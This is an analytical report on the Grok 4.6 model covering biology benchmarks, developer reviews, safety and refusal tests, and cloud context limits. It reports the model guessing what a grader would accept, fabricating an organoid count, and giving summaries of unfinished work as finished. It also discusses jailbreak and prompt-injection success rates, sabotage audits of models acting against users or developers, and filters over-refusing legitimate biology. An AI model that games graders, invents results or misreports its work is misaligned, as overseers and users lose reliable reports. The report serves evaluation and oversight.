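Grok 4.5 treated roughly 10,785 measurements from eight donors as independent samples. Measurements from the same donor tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of measurements from different donors. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent samples. If all the measurements from each donor were identical, Grok 4.5's method would make the result look about 37 times more precise than it is, because √(10,785/8) ≈ 37. A meaningless difference of 0.1 standard errors would look like 3.7, well past the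 usual cutoff of about 2.

Grok 4.5 called all ten genes significant and failed all three attempts. Grok 4.6 was right all three times. It recognized that there were only eight donors, combined the measurements from each donor, and found no significant genes.

In a second spatial task, Grok 4.6 corrected a problem that Grok 4.5 had identified but left in its answer. Grok 4.5 calculated a score of 2.59 for how strongly certain neurons clustered. It wrote in its notes that this mostly reflected their shared location in one brain region, the striatum, but submitted the score anyway. Grok 4.6 repeated the calculation within the striatum and got 1.0, which meant the neurons were randomly mixed. *GeneBench-Pro*, a benchmark of longer biology analyses, found the same weakness in other companies' models, which often identified a warning sign without changing the analysis.

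Grok 4.6 also cross-checked its results on a task about which stretches of DNA are accessible in a cell. It compared several statistical methods and chose the value that stayed stable. Grok 4.5 used one method, and its answers ranged from 44.7 to 86.4. Grok 4.6 again passed all three attempts, while Grok 4.5 passed none.

LatchBio picked these examples because they went from complete failure to complete success, so they don't show how common such improvements were. The two spatial tasks probably come from SpatialBench, the one benchmark where the overall score fell. If so, Grok 4.6 must have lost more on other tasks there than it gained on these two.

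### Correct answers abandoned

Grok 4.6 sometimes reached a good answer, declared the task finished, and then reopened it. In one run it wrote a final answer five times.

Grok 4.6 had to set a threshold for separating real signal from background. Analysts often rank the barcodes by how many molecules the instrument detected for each. The resulting curve has a "knee", a sharp bend where real signal gives way to background. Grok 4.6 found knees between 638 and 979 across the samples, with a median of 824.5, and set a reasonable threshold of 800.

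It then recalled that the literature on Slide-seqV2, a method for mapping gene activity in tissue, recommended 50 to 100. It changed its answer to 200 and again declared the task finished. Finally, it submitted 100, on the grounds that "the evaluation setup expects 100 as the answer". No calculation on the data supported that number. On the same task, Grok 4.5 calculated one value and reported it.

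The model was guessing which answer the grader would accept, which the final answer alone wouldn't reveal. It did something similar when asked which genes cells need to survive. It found a cutoff that gave exactly 553 genes, a number it recalled from a paper, and treated the match as a success, but then submitted 6,917. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Small-Molecule Preclinical Pharmacology* found that other models also relied on the literature over the data they were given.

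Rechecking seems to have helped when the model ran a new calculation on the data, and hurt when it compared a finished calculation with something it remembered. When an answer changes, a person supervising the agent could check whether the transcript shows a new result that justifies the change.

### Missing data and broken tokens

In more than 10% of runs, Grok 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't see the data, even though it had already listed the files. That is more than 170 runs if all 1,716 used Grok 4.6. LatchBio found this fault rare or absent in Grok 4.5.

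The model often recovered. In one run, it wrote that it had no access to the DNA sequencing files and no way to run the analysis software, then ran the software and reported about 236 million matched sequences. Such a run may still pass, but it wastes some tokens.

In other runs, Grok 4.6 made up results. One task involved an image of organoids, small clusters of cells grown to resemble an organ. Grok 4.6 asked the user to upload the image, although it was already in the data folder. It then wrote "Since I can't actually write files, I'll simulate the output" and made up a count of 46 living organoids. Someone who saw only the result file would have no reason to doubt the number. The share of affected runs that ended this way matters more than the 10% figure, but LatchBio doesn't report it.

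The model may have learned these statements from text written by chatbots without tools, for which "I can't open files" was true. The models that screened Grok 4.6's example runs could have missed some of this text. This is speculative, since neither company has publicly investigated the cause.

LatchBio also counted corrupted output on tasks that both Groks attempted:

| Fault | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
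|---|---|---|
| Tokens split in the wrong place | 21 | 226 |
| End-of-output markers leaked into the text | 7 | 134 |
| Loops repeating the same text | 0 | 4 |

Some of the increase is due to longer reasoning, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If the error rate per token had stayed the same, five to eight times as much reasoning would have produced about 105 to 168 split tokens instead of the observed 226. The leaked markers rose by a factor of 19, so length explains a smaller share of that increase.

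These faults can break an agent run. In one example, a stray space appeared inside the name of a gene set in the model's code, so the code would refer to a name that didn't exist. In another, the space was inside the command that signals to the harness that the task is finished. LatchBio found that the corruption tended to increase as the reasoning got longer, which could make it a bigger problem in long jobs. A fault in SpaceXAI's serving software could also have contributed, especially so soon after the launch.

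### Developers' accounts

The most detailed favorable account is *Grok 4.6 – A field guide* by Eric Zakariasson, who works at Cursor and had used the model daily for several weeks before its release. He praises the model's speed and informative progress reports. Because Cursor helped build the model and sells access to it, the weaknesses he acknowledges are more useful evidence than his praise.

Zakariasson had the model build a spreadsheet app, once from a two-page specification and once from three sentences, and got nearly identical results. Adding one sentence that asked the model to use the app and check it made more difference than the length of the specification. The model then opened the app, clicked through it as a user would, tested nested formulas and fixed the problems it found. This suggests that Grok 4.6 does not reliably test its work this way unless asked.

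Zakariasson also asked for a presentation mode in Excalidraw, an open-source drawing program. On one run, the model's summary read as if the work was finished, but adding a view didn't work. Asking the model to run and demonstrate the feature exposed a broken import, a line that fails to load another part of the program. Zakariasson now writes down what counts as finished instead of trusting the summary.

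The model is best at checking websites because it can read the page as text and compare a screenshot with the intended design. It has more trouble checking 3D scenes, video and simulated physics, because a single image doesn't show whether things move correctly.

Theo, a YouTuber and the developer of T3 Code, was more critical. YouTube Summaries' *Grok 4.6 catches up on benchmarks but loses its edge* is a written version of Theo's video review. It repeatedly calls GPT-5.6 Sol "Sonnet", so its finer details may be unreliable. It mentions no tie between Theo and SpaceXAI, though T3 Code connects to Cursor's software.

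Theo asked Grok 4.6 to turn a 2D fish game into 3D, and the result opened to a black screen. After feedback and a screenshot, the model produced a game with the left and right controls reversed and the ground in the wrong place. In an earlier review, YouTube Summaries reported that Grok 4.5 was the first model Theo found "almost decent" at this task, although it also swapped the controls. This is one trial, but it goes against SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.6 makes stronger first versions of visual projects. It also suggests the model either didn't open the game before handing it over or opened it and didn't fix the problems.

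Grok 4.6 did much better on Theo's existing code. It did a sensible security audit, wrote a change of about 1,000 lines to T3 Code, and saw it through review. It then searched Theo's past sessions for cases the change had missed and wrote a second change. Theo still didn't plan to keep using the model, because it had lost some of Grok 4.5's advantage in speed and cost.

*Grok 4.6 is here* also describes Grok 4.6 as slower than Grok 4.5, but still fast enough and good overall. The writer had used the model only a little and declined to judge its performance on long runs.

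GitHub (2026), which sells access to Grok 4.6 in its Copilot coding assistant, said the model performed "especially well" on longer tasks in internal tests, but gave no figures or comparison with other models.

### Self-testing on long jobs

The archive of Agents on Rails runs that Kryukov and Petrov published is the best public record for checking SpaceXAI's claim, because anyone could count how often Grok 4.6 tested its work in those runs. But the test didn't include Grok 4.5, so the archive can't show whether Grok 4.6 tests its work more often than Grok 4.5 did.

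Their analysis also suggests that how often a model tests its work might not matter much. Most models ran the test suite three to six times per run, while the Chinese model GLM 5.3 ran it about 20 times. Neither the number of times a model ran the suite nor the number of checks after its last edit predicted success.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) seems to contradict this. The successful coding runs it studied stood out because the agent made a substantive check between changing the code and declaring the task complete. Failed runs often relied on superficial tests that didn't reproduce the original fault.

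The two findings are compatible because Kryukov and Petrov counted checks, while the other researchers looked at what the checks tested. In the median function from the start of this report, JavaScript's default sort puts 10 before 9. A test with the list 1, 2, 3 passes whether or not the agent has fixed that fault, so running it 20 times would not help. A single test with the list 10, 9, 1 would fail until the agent fixed the sort.

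LatchBio's study can't settle the question either, because SpaceXAI's claim is about longer runs. The median TxBench run took 14 turns, whereas Grok 4.6 averaged about 53 per task on AA-Briefcase, according to Artificial Analysis. *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* describes LatchBio's test of longer work, in which agents start from raw or nearly raw data and have to choose their own methods. The best system passed 16 of 63 runs, but the August study of Grok 4.6 didn't include this test.

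Grok 4.6 may well test its own work more than Grok 4.5 does on long jobs, since SpaceXAI watched many such runs and could have encouraged this in training. But no public evidence shows how large the change is or whether it makes the finished work more reliable. Any benefit on very long coding jobs was probably small, since the gain on SWE-Marathon was only 2.5 points.

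## Safety tests before and after release

In SpaceXAI's own tests, Grok 4.6 refuses nearly all openly dangerous requests, but it does much less well when the danger is in the files it has to work on. On 1 September, LatchBio published a test in which an updated version refused disguised biological hazards 59.2% of the time. That version still had the best balance of caution and usefulness LatchBio had found in any model. The safety evidence is weakest for agent work, even though SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.6 mainly for that purpose. The company published less about how the model behaves as an agent than it had about an older Grok in April.

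### The model card and its revision

SpaceXAI's model card for Grok 4.6 is dated 12 August, the day of the release, and a stored copy shows that it existed by 13 August. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026), dated 13 August, wrongly reported that SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.6 without a model card. It also reported that the previous release had none.

The mistake was easy to believe given the company's record. Axios reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, but SpaceXAI dated that model's card 14 July. A year earlier, the company had released Grok 4 without a card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

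SpaceXAI corrected four results on 17 August. Three are from safety tests: HackerBench (hacking requests), a test on self-harm, and MASK (honesty). The fourth is from the legal benchmark. The list of changes leaves out the old scores, so we can't tell from it whether the corrections made Grok 4.6 look safer or less safe.

### What the model can do and what it agrees to do

SpaceXAI ran two kinds of safety test. For capability tests, it switched off the safeguards that customers' requests normally go through, to measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. For refusal tests, it left the safeguards on and usually measured the compliance rate, which is the share of requests the model should refuse but carries out.

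The share of harmful requests a model agrees to and the share it can carry out are much more informative together than alone. If a model agrees to 7% of harmful requests and can carry out 40% of those, it gives working help with about 3% of all harmful requests. If the next version can carry out 80%, that figure doubles, even though the model refuses just as often.

SpaceXAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests and gives it standing instructions on honesty and dangerous topics. On some products, it also runs filters that detect requests about weapons, self-harm, cyberattacks and child abuse, but it doesn't list which products have them. A refusal score measured with all these safeguards on may therefore overstate the protection some customers get, perhaps including those who use the model through another company's service.

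### Cybersecurity

SpaceXAI reports these results with safeguards off and both models at high effort:

| Test | What the model has to do | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce crashes and build exploits for known flaws | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| CVE-Bench | Exploit known flaws in web applications | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Answer multiple-choice questions on hacking | 83.2% | 90.1% |
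| SecureCodeReview | Fix security flaws without adding new ones | 49.4% | 58.7% |

The company concludes that the gains are mostly in defense, and the largest gain, on SecureCodeReview, supports this. But Grok 4.6 also improved on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks. Attack and defense skills also overlap a great deal, because both require understanding the flaw.

Grok 4.6 did about as well as Grok 4.5 on CyberGym. SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.5 a score of 80.4% in July, which would make Grok 4.6 slightly worse. GPT-5.5's score changed much more between the two cards, from 73.7% to 81.8%, and SpaceXAI doesn't explain why. Grok 4.6 seems about as good at exploiting known flaws as its rivals, including GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (78.1%). The August comparison leaves out Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had the highest score in July, 83.8%.

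SpaceXAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6, and says they corroborated the company's findings on cyber capabilities. It doesn't name the evaluators or publish their results.

HackerBench, SpaceXAI's own set of hacking tasks, tests models with their safeguards on. It mixes harmless tasks with requests that the company thinks a model should refuse. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of those requests, compared with 7.8% for Grok 4.5, 22.8% for Opus 4.8, 25.0% for GPT-5.5 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

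Those gaps are large, but they don't show that Sol's safeguards are five times worse. The test includes borderline requests and dual-use ones, which could help either an attacker or a defender. OpenAI may allow some of these on purpose, whereas SpaceXAI trained its model to follow the same policy it used to write the test. The comparison also leaves out Claude Fable 5 and its cybersecurity filters.

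Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless tasks, so its low compliance rate doesn't seem to come from refusing everything. GPT-5.5 refused 1.1% of them, which would fit one refusal in about 90 tasks. If the set is that small, a model that wrongly refuses up to about 3% of the time could still refuse none by chance.

### Biology and chemistry

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) presents problems from virology experiments and measures whether a model can work out what went wrong. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% with safeguards off. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which the company published in April under its old name, lists a human baseline of 22% for the same test. It also has results for two multiple-choice tests of knowledge that could help someone make weapons:

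| Test | Human baseline | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22% | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | 61% | 91% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| WMDP-Chem | 43% | 90% | 87.3% | 85.3% |

Grok 4.6's VCT score is three times the human expert baseline. xAI cautions that such baselines probably underestimate experts who know a question's subject well. The test also covers only some of the skills laboratory work requires, since diagnosing a failed experiment on paper is easier than making the next one succeed. Even so, a model that outscores experts by this much at troubleshooting could help someone with bad intentions and some training.

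The VCT score rose 11.5 points between April and July, before Grok 4.6, and only 1.9 points after that. On other biology tests, Grok 4.6 gained almost 10 points in everyday laboratory skills but fell from 87.0% to 79.6% at finding the most important mistake in a written protocol. These scores suggest that Grok 4.6 is about as capable as Grok 4.5 in the dangerous parts of biology.

### Thresholds without numbers

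SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 is below the safety thresholds in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, the policy that governs whether it may release a model. The current edition, in effect since 30 June (xAI, 2026), covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people.

For each risk, the company compares the model with its acceptance criteria, adds a safety margin, and releases the model only if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. But the public text contains no numerical thresholds and doesn't describe the "risk tiers" it mentions, so outsiders can't tell what VCT score would be too high, or how close 67.4% is to that limit.

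In the previous edition, from December, xAI (2025) did set two numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on MASK had to be below 50%. The second limit was lenient, since even Grok 4, with a rate of 43%, would have met it.

Grok 4.6 would probably meet both of the old limits. SpaceXAI reports that the model answered none of the dangerous queries in its biology and chemistry tests, though these may not be the same questions as in December. Its reported dishonesty rate is 1.90%. However, both limits applied to what a model agrees to do, so they wouldn't have capped a capability score such as VCT either.

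SpaceXAI interprets the biology scores as showing that Grok 4.6 gives limited practical help to "an already-trained actor". This assessment doesn't cover people with less training, who might gain more. An uplift study could test this by having some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. The framework lists such studies among the methods the company may use, but SpaceXAI reports none for Grok 4.6.

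xAI also revised its framework's assessment of cyber risk within six months. In December, it wrote that outside tests placed its models below human professionals at offensive hacking, so it relied on its basic refusal policy. By June, it was warning that leading models in agent harnesses could already give attackers meaningful help. SpaceXAI doesn't compare Grok 4.6's cyber scores with any threshold.

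### Changes since Grok 4.5

The refusal and honesty tests moved in both directions. These are failure rates, so lower is better:

| Test | What counts as a failure | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks | Helping after an attempt to get past the safeguards | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| General refusals | Helping with a harmful request | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Dangerous biology queries | Not refusing | 2.1% | 0.0% |
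| Dangerous chemistry queries | Not refusing | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Radiological and nuclear queries | Not refusing | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Child safety | Helping with a prohibited request | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| StrongREJECT | Helping with a harmful request from a public test set | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Self-harm | Assisting, or failing to offer support | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| MASK-Rectified | Lying under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
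| Sycophancy | Giving up a right answer to agree with the user | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Scale AI ran the radiological and nuclear test. SpaceXAI doesn't credit an outside tester for any of the others.

**Jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The table's apparent best result, a fall from 0.73% to 0.04%, may be based on two different sets of attacks. In July, SpaceXAI said the 0.73% covered both single messages and longer conversations. In August, it gave longer conversations a separate row, where Grok 4.6 complied 1.0% of the time and Grok 4.5 has no score. If the new table reuses the July figure, part of the improvement comes from moving some of the harder cases to that row.

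On StrongREJECT, by contrast, failures increased. SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so it's unclear whether the increase could be chance. With 300 prompts, failures would have risen from about 5 to about 12, which chance could just about explain. With 3,000, they would have risen from 45 to 117, too large an increase to be chance. Either way, the result doesn't fit the idea that Grok 4.6 became almost 20 times harder to jailbreak.

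Low jailbreak rates in SpaceXAI's own tests may not show strong resistance to attack. Grok 4.5's rate was under 1% in the company's test, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI two weeks before Grok 4.6 came out, ranked its safeguards as the weakest among four leading models. Grok 4.6's 0.04% rate needs a similar outside check before anyone relies on it.

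**Honesty.** In MASK, testers record a model's answer to a question, pressure it to give a different one, and compare the two. With 1,000 questions, Grok 4.6's 1.90% would be 19 lies instead of about 7, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. The rate is still low, but the hallucination rate in SpaceXAI's factuality test also rose, and LatchBio found invented results in some of the model's transcripts. These faults differ from lying under pressure. A model can make up a cell count without being pressed to lie, and MASK wouldn't detect that.

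Comparing the 1.90% dishonesty rate with older Groks' rates would be misleading. Grok 4.20's rate was 27% in April, but SpaceXAI now uses a corrected grading method that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. The company doesn't say how much of the drop comes from the new method.

The model fails the self-harm test if it refuses a request without telling the person where to get help, or if it doesn't recognize that a message implies a crisis. Failures rose by about three per 1,000 conversations, but we can't tell whether the model got worse without knowing how many conversations were tested.

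### LatchBio's test of disguised hazards

The companies LatchBio and American Wetware designed a test of whether agents can tell dangerous biology from legitimate research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes 107 tasks written by 14 experts. The 61 routine tasks come from published studies but contain words that might trigger a filter. One is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms.

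The other 46 are red-team tasks, fictional requests that look like ordinary research but have a hazard in the attached data. In one, the user wants help producing a protein, and the agent has to analyze the data file to discover that the protein is toxic and that it should refuse.

In July, Wintermute and colleagues tested leading models in 16 combinations of model and harness, including the older Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.20, and ran each task three times. Nearly every combination refused routine, legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

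This is probably because the safeguards reacted to words. Combinations that refused many hazardous tasks also refused many routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which can block a request before the model opens a file. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

Grok 4.6 did much better. According to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), it refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. LatchBio reports that no other model scored above 50% on both.

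LatchBio combines the two rates using a harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A model that refuses everything gets 100% on the hazardous tasks and 0% on the routine ones. An ordinary average would give it 50%, but the harmonic mean gives it zero. Grok 4.6's two rates give about 62%, close to the 62.1% that SpaceXAI reports as its average across harnesses.

The harmonic mean weights both kinds of mistake equally. SpaceXAI also says it considers the risk of refusing useful biology as serious as the risk of helping a malicious user. Someone who worries mainly about a biological attack could reasonably prefer a stricter model. In July, Claude Opus models had refused up to 62% of the hazardous tasks, slightly more than Grok 4.6, but had also refused far more legitimate research.

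LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning. The model compared the stated purpose of a task with the contents of the files and refused when they didn't match. It helped with work to neutralize toxins but declined to redesign them. Checking the purpose against the files is a better basis for refusing than a list of alarming words, and it seems to be why the model could be cautious without blocking most ordinary work.

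### Why 100% became 59%

In a test that also included harmless queries, SpaceXAI reports 100% refusal recall on dangerous biology queries, meaning that Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous one. This doesn't contradict LatchBio's 59.2%. The main reason is probably that LatchBio's experts worded their hazardous tasks to look harmless, whereas a reader could presumably recognize most of SpaceXAI's dangerous queries from the text.

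Recall also covers only the dangerous queries, so a model that refused every biology question would score 100% too. SpaceXAI's set includes harmless queries, but the company doesn't report how many of them Grok 4.6 refused. LatchBio's figure of 64.8% for routine tasks does cover harmless queries, but it comes from a different set of questions.

The size of SpaceXAI's set is also unknown. Grok 4.5's 97.9% could mean one miss in about 47 queries. If the set was that small, a model that fails up to 6% of the time could get a perfect score by luck.

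The two results also come from different versions of the model. SpaceXAI tested the version it released in August, while LatchBio tested the one available around the end of that month and found it significantly better than the earlier versions of Grok 4.6 it had tried. The version SpaceXAI tested would probably have scored below 62.1% on LatchBio's test, though LatchBio doesn't say by how much.

LatchBio's result is more relevant to an agent that works on a customer's files. LatchBio counted a task as accepted if the agent tried to do it, whether or not the answer would have worked, so the result doesn't mean that Grok 4.6 would help make a weapon 41% of the time. The set also had only 46 hazardous tasks, so the margin of error on 59.2% is about 14 points either way, and the model might not stay above 50% on a new set.

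SpaceXAI calls the analysis independent and announced it the day LatchBio published it. Only two of the 107 tasks are public, so SpaceXAI is unlikely to have trained the model on the rest. SpaceXAI could have trained the updated version on similar tasks, because the design had been public since July. That would be a sensible way to improve a safeguard, but the model might then do less well on kinds of hazards LatchBio didn't include.

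LatchBio also tests whether agents can do useful biosecurity work, such as tracking pathogens from messy genetic data. Grok 4.6 succeeded 53.5% of the time, behind Claude Opus 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could help a public health team, but someone would have to check its results.

### Missing tests of agent behavior

Forkast was wrong about the model card, but its headline also complained that SpaceXAI won't document what the model does autonomously. There is something to that. For Grok 4.20, xAI had published a section on loss of control and several tests of the model as an agent. None of these results has a counterpart in the Grok 4.6 card:

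| Test | What it measures | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Carrying out openly malicious tasks as an agent | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Obeying hostile instructions in material the agent reads | 33% |
| Sabotage audit, user | Acting against the user's interests | 14% |
| Sabotage audit, developer | Acting against xAI's interests | 4% |
| Evaluation awareness | Remarking that the situation looks like a test | 9% |
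| MakeMeSay | Manipulating another model into saying a code word | 8% |

I would most like to see the AgentHarm result repeated. In ordinary chat, Grok 4.20 failed to refuse about 0% of harmful requests, but as an agent it carried out 30% of openly malicious tasks. A low failure rate in chat therefore doesn't show that the same model is safe with tools. SpaceXAI says its refusal results for Grok 4.6 also apply to Grok Build, but that assurance is not a score on agent tasks.

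AgentDojo matters because it tests attacks that can succeed even when the user has done nothing wrong. A coding agent reads web pages, error messages and other people's files, any of which could contain an attacker's instructions. A third of such attacks succeeded against Grok 4.20. xAI says in its June framework that it continually evaluates its models against them, so it probably has a figure for Grok 4.6. Until it publishes one, developers would be wise to limit what the agent can do without approval, especially after it has read outside material.

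The sabotage audit put Grok 4.20 in invented situations, some involving serious wrongdoing by the people it worked for. The model occasionally acted against them without being told to. Its failure rates were lower than those of earlier Groks, but Grok 4.6 works longer with less supervision, so a new audit would have been useful. SpaceXAI reports one related test for Grok 4.6, in which long-running jailbreak attempts, some involving malicious use, succeeded 1.0% of the time.

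The framework may explain some of the omissions. It requires a full risk assessment at least once a year and allows smaller ones when the company updates a model. SpaceXAI may have treated Grok 4.6 as an update to Grok 4.5, which its rules would allow. But it published no result for the model on harmful manipulation, one of the framework's four risks.

Besides FalseClaimBench, SpaceXAI also dropped a bias test that had appeared in the Grok 4.5 card. The test measures political and similar bias by comparing a model's answers to opposite framings of the same contentious question. SpaceXAI reported a bias rate of 20.4% for Grok 4.5, by far that model's highest failure rate among the behavior tests, but reports no figure for Grok 4.6.

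Grok 4.7 followed in September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes safety upgrades in the new model, so Grok 4.6's refusal rates are a poor guide to it.

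## Context length and terms on Microsoft Foundry and other clouds

Grok 4.6 accepts up to 500,000 tokens at once through SpaceXAI's own API, but the limits can be much lower on the cloud platforms where many businesses buy AI models. Microsoft listed a context window of 200,000 tokens on its Foundry platform. Google lists a slightly larger window than SpaceXAI does, but its standard per-minute token quota is smaller than a single prompt that fills the window.

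### What 500,000 tokens can hold

A 500,000-token window holds about 350,000 to 400,000 words of ordinary text, or hundreds of pages, according to Jin (2026) in *Grok 4.6 Илона Маска добрался до Microsoft Foundry*. At roughly ten tokens per line, it holds about 50,000 lines of code. An agent can't use the whole window for documents, because it also has to hold the agent's instructions, its list of tools and everything it writes during the job.

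Grok 4.6's context window is the same size as Grok 4.5's but smaller than Grok 4.3's. Classmethod's *I tried xAI's Grok 4.6, which became available on Amazon Bedrock* lists 1 million tokens for Grok 4.3 on Amazon's service, which did not offer Grok 4.5. Several rival models that Google sells alongside Grok, including its own Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, also accept about 1 million tokens.

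The AA-Briefcase results suggest that an agent adds about 3,900 tokens per turn, assuming every turn adds the same amount of text. At that rate, it would fill a 200,000-token window after about 51 turns, two fewer than the average task took, and a 500,000-token window after about 128.

When the harness shortens a full record, it can easily drop something important. Suppose a developer begins by telling the agent not to rename a certain function. A summary might keep the list of changed files but omit that instruction, and the agent could then rename the function hours into the job.

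### Accepting long input and using it well

A large context window guarantees only that the model will accept the text. Finding the termination date in one of 40 contracts is fairly easy because the answer is in one place, but checking whether any two of the contracts contradict each other is much harder, even though the input is the same length. A model's accuracy can also fall as the input grows, long before the input reaches the limit.

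SpaceXAI's model card has no dedicated long-context test. On Artificial Analysis's two long-document tests, Grok 4.6 scored 81.0% on AA-LCR and 17.2% on GDP.pdf, a gap so large that the difficulty of the questions must matter a great deal. Neither score shows whether the model gets worse between, say, 50,000 and 450,000 tokens. A tester could measure this by asking the same questions with different amounts of irrelevant text around the answers.

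LatchBio saw Grok 4.6 lose track of its data files in some runs, which is a reason to want that test. Those tasks were short, so the context window was probably far from full.

### The conflicting figures for Foundry

Foundry is Microsoft's platform for comparing, testing and running AI models. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) announced on 26 August that the model was available there with a context window of 500,000 tokens. Microsoft's own announcement, which Argon Systems reposted as *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*, describes a public preview, a release that customers can try before Microsoft considers it finished. Prices per million tokens were $2 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $6 for output, the same as SpaceXAI's standard rates. Microsoft's announcement didn't give a window size, but on 29 August its catalog page listed 200,000 tokens, with output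 limited to 128,000.

Microsoft's figure is very likely the one that applied on Foundry. SpaceXAI seems to have used a standard description of the model, since Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), used almost the same sentence when it added Grok 4.6 to its cloud for the US government. xAI's June setup guide, *Microsoft Foundry*, also tells customers to check the model's page in Microsoft's catalog for the current context window.

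Microsoft had previously set a lower context limit on Grok 4.3. AWS's *Grok 4.3* lists a 1-million-token window for the model, while Windows Report's *Microsoft Adds Grok 4.3 to Foundry for Enterprise AI Workflows* describes a 200,000-token window as a major highlight of the Foundry version.

It's unclear whether Microsoft has since raised the limit for Grok 4.6. It still listed Grok 4.3 at 200,000 tokens on 21 September, so it seems slow to raise these limits. A customer could test this with a single 210,000-token prompt, which would cost less than a dollar.

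The difference can break an agent that works elsewhere. A harness that waits until 450,000 tokens to summarize the record would send Foundry requests that are far too long. Context windows usually cover input and output together, so a developer who reserved the full 128,000 tokens for the answer would have only 72,000 left for everything else. That output limit is still much higher than the 8,192 tokens Microsoft lists for Grok 4.3.

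### Google's quota is smaller than its window

Google released Grok 4.6 in preview on 21 August and made it generally available (GA) on 18 September, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google's page for the model shows the status "GA" beside the August release date, which makes the two dates easy to confuse. Google charges the usual $2 and $6, according to AI/TLDR's *Daily Digest* (2026).

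| Provider | Window in tokens | Status | Date of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | 200,000 | Preview | 29 August |
| Amazon Bedrock | 500,000 | Active | 8 September |
| Google Cloud | 524,288 | General availability | 11 October |

Google's figure is 2^19, so it may be SpaceXAI's window rounded to a power of two. It's safer to plan for 500,000 tokens.

The more important limit is Google's quota of 188,000 input tokens, 16,000 output tokens and 13 requests per minute. Unlike the context window, which limits a single request, a quota limits how much a customer can send over time. Databricks, which sells model access in a similar way, defines an input quota as the most tokens it will process within 60 seconds. Microsoft tells customers that the two limits are unrelated, so a quota can be smaller than the window.

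A prompt that fills Google's window would use almost three minutes' worth of quota. Waiting three minutes may not help, because unused quota usually doesn't accumulate. If Google enforces the quota strictly, the largest prompt a customer can send is 188,000 tokens, which is less than Microsoft allows. Google may be more lenient, for example by accepting one oversized request and blocking the ones after it. But a customer who needs the full window should ask for a higher quota and test it before building anything that depends on it.

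An agent can hit the quota long before its record is that long. At 100,000 tokens, it can take fewer than two steps per minute, assuming Google counts cached input. An average AA-Briefcase task, with 5.5 million input tokens, would take at least 29 minutes. Two agents sharing the quota would each take about twice as long.

SpaceXAI's documentation lists a limit of 50 million tokens per minute for its own API, enough for 100 full context windows. New customers may get less, since the limits rise with a customer's total spending, according to xAI's *Rate Limits*. In June, before Grok 4.6 came out, Microsoft's default limit for most models from other companies was 400,000 tokens per minute. If that limit applied to Grok 4.6, a customer could send two full Foundry context windows per minute. AWS sets quotas by account and may adjust them for factors such as payment history.

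### What a cloud adds for a business

Much of Foundry's appeal is administrative. A company that already uses Azure, Microsoft's cloud, can pay for Grok 4.6 on the same bill, use its existing accounts to control which employees and programs can call the model, and keep the traffic on a private network. Microsoft also provides support and service guarantees for the models it sells directly, though cloud companies usually exclude previews from such guarantees. Customers still have to follow SpaceXAI's acceptable use policy, which SpaceXAI can enforce directly under Microsoft's terms.

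Amazon's equivalent service is Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) describes logs of each call, usage metrics and itemized costs. AWS returns the model's reasoning only in encrypted form, so a company could see which commands an agent ran but couldn't read the kind of reasoning in which LatchBio found Grok 4.6 guessing what the grader wanted.

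AWS also offers a Flex tier at half the standard rate for work that can wait, and a Priority tier at 75% above the standard rate for faster processing. The coding job that costs $4.60 at standard rates would cost $2.30 on Flex and $8.05 on Priority. AWS doesn't list the surcharge that SpaceXAI applies to long prompts. If it doesn't charge one, Bedrock would cost half as much as SpaceXAI for any request above 200,000 tokens.

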